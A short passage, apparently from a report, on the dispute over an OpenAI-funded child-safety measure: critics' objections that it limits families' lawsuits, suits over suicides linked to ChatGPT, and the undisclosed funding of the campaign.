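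The remedy is disputed too. The measure would probably have protected some children, because it would have required companies to identify young users and banned some manipulative features. In March a group of child-safety and technology organisations wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said the measure was "designed to protect OpenAI, not children" because its protections were too narrow and it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. A charity asked to endorse the measure could have weighed that limit on lawsuits much more carefully if it had known that OpenAI was paying for the campaign.
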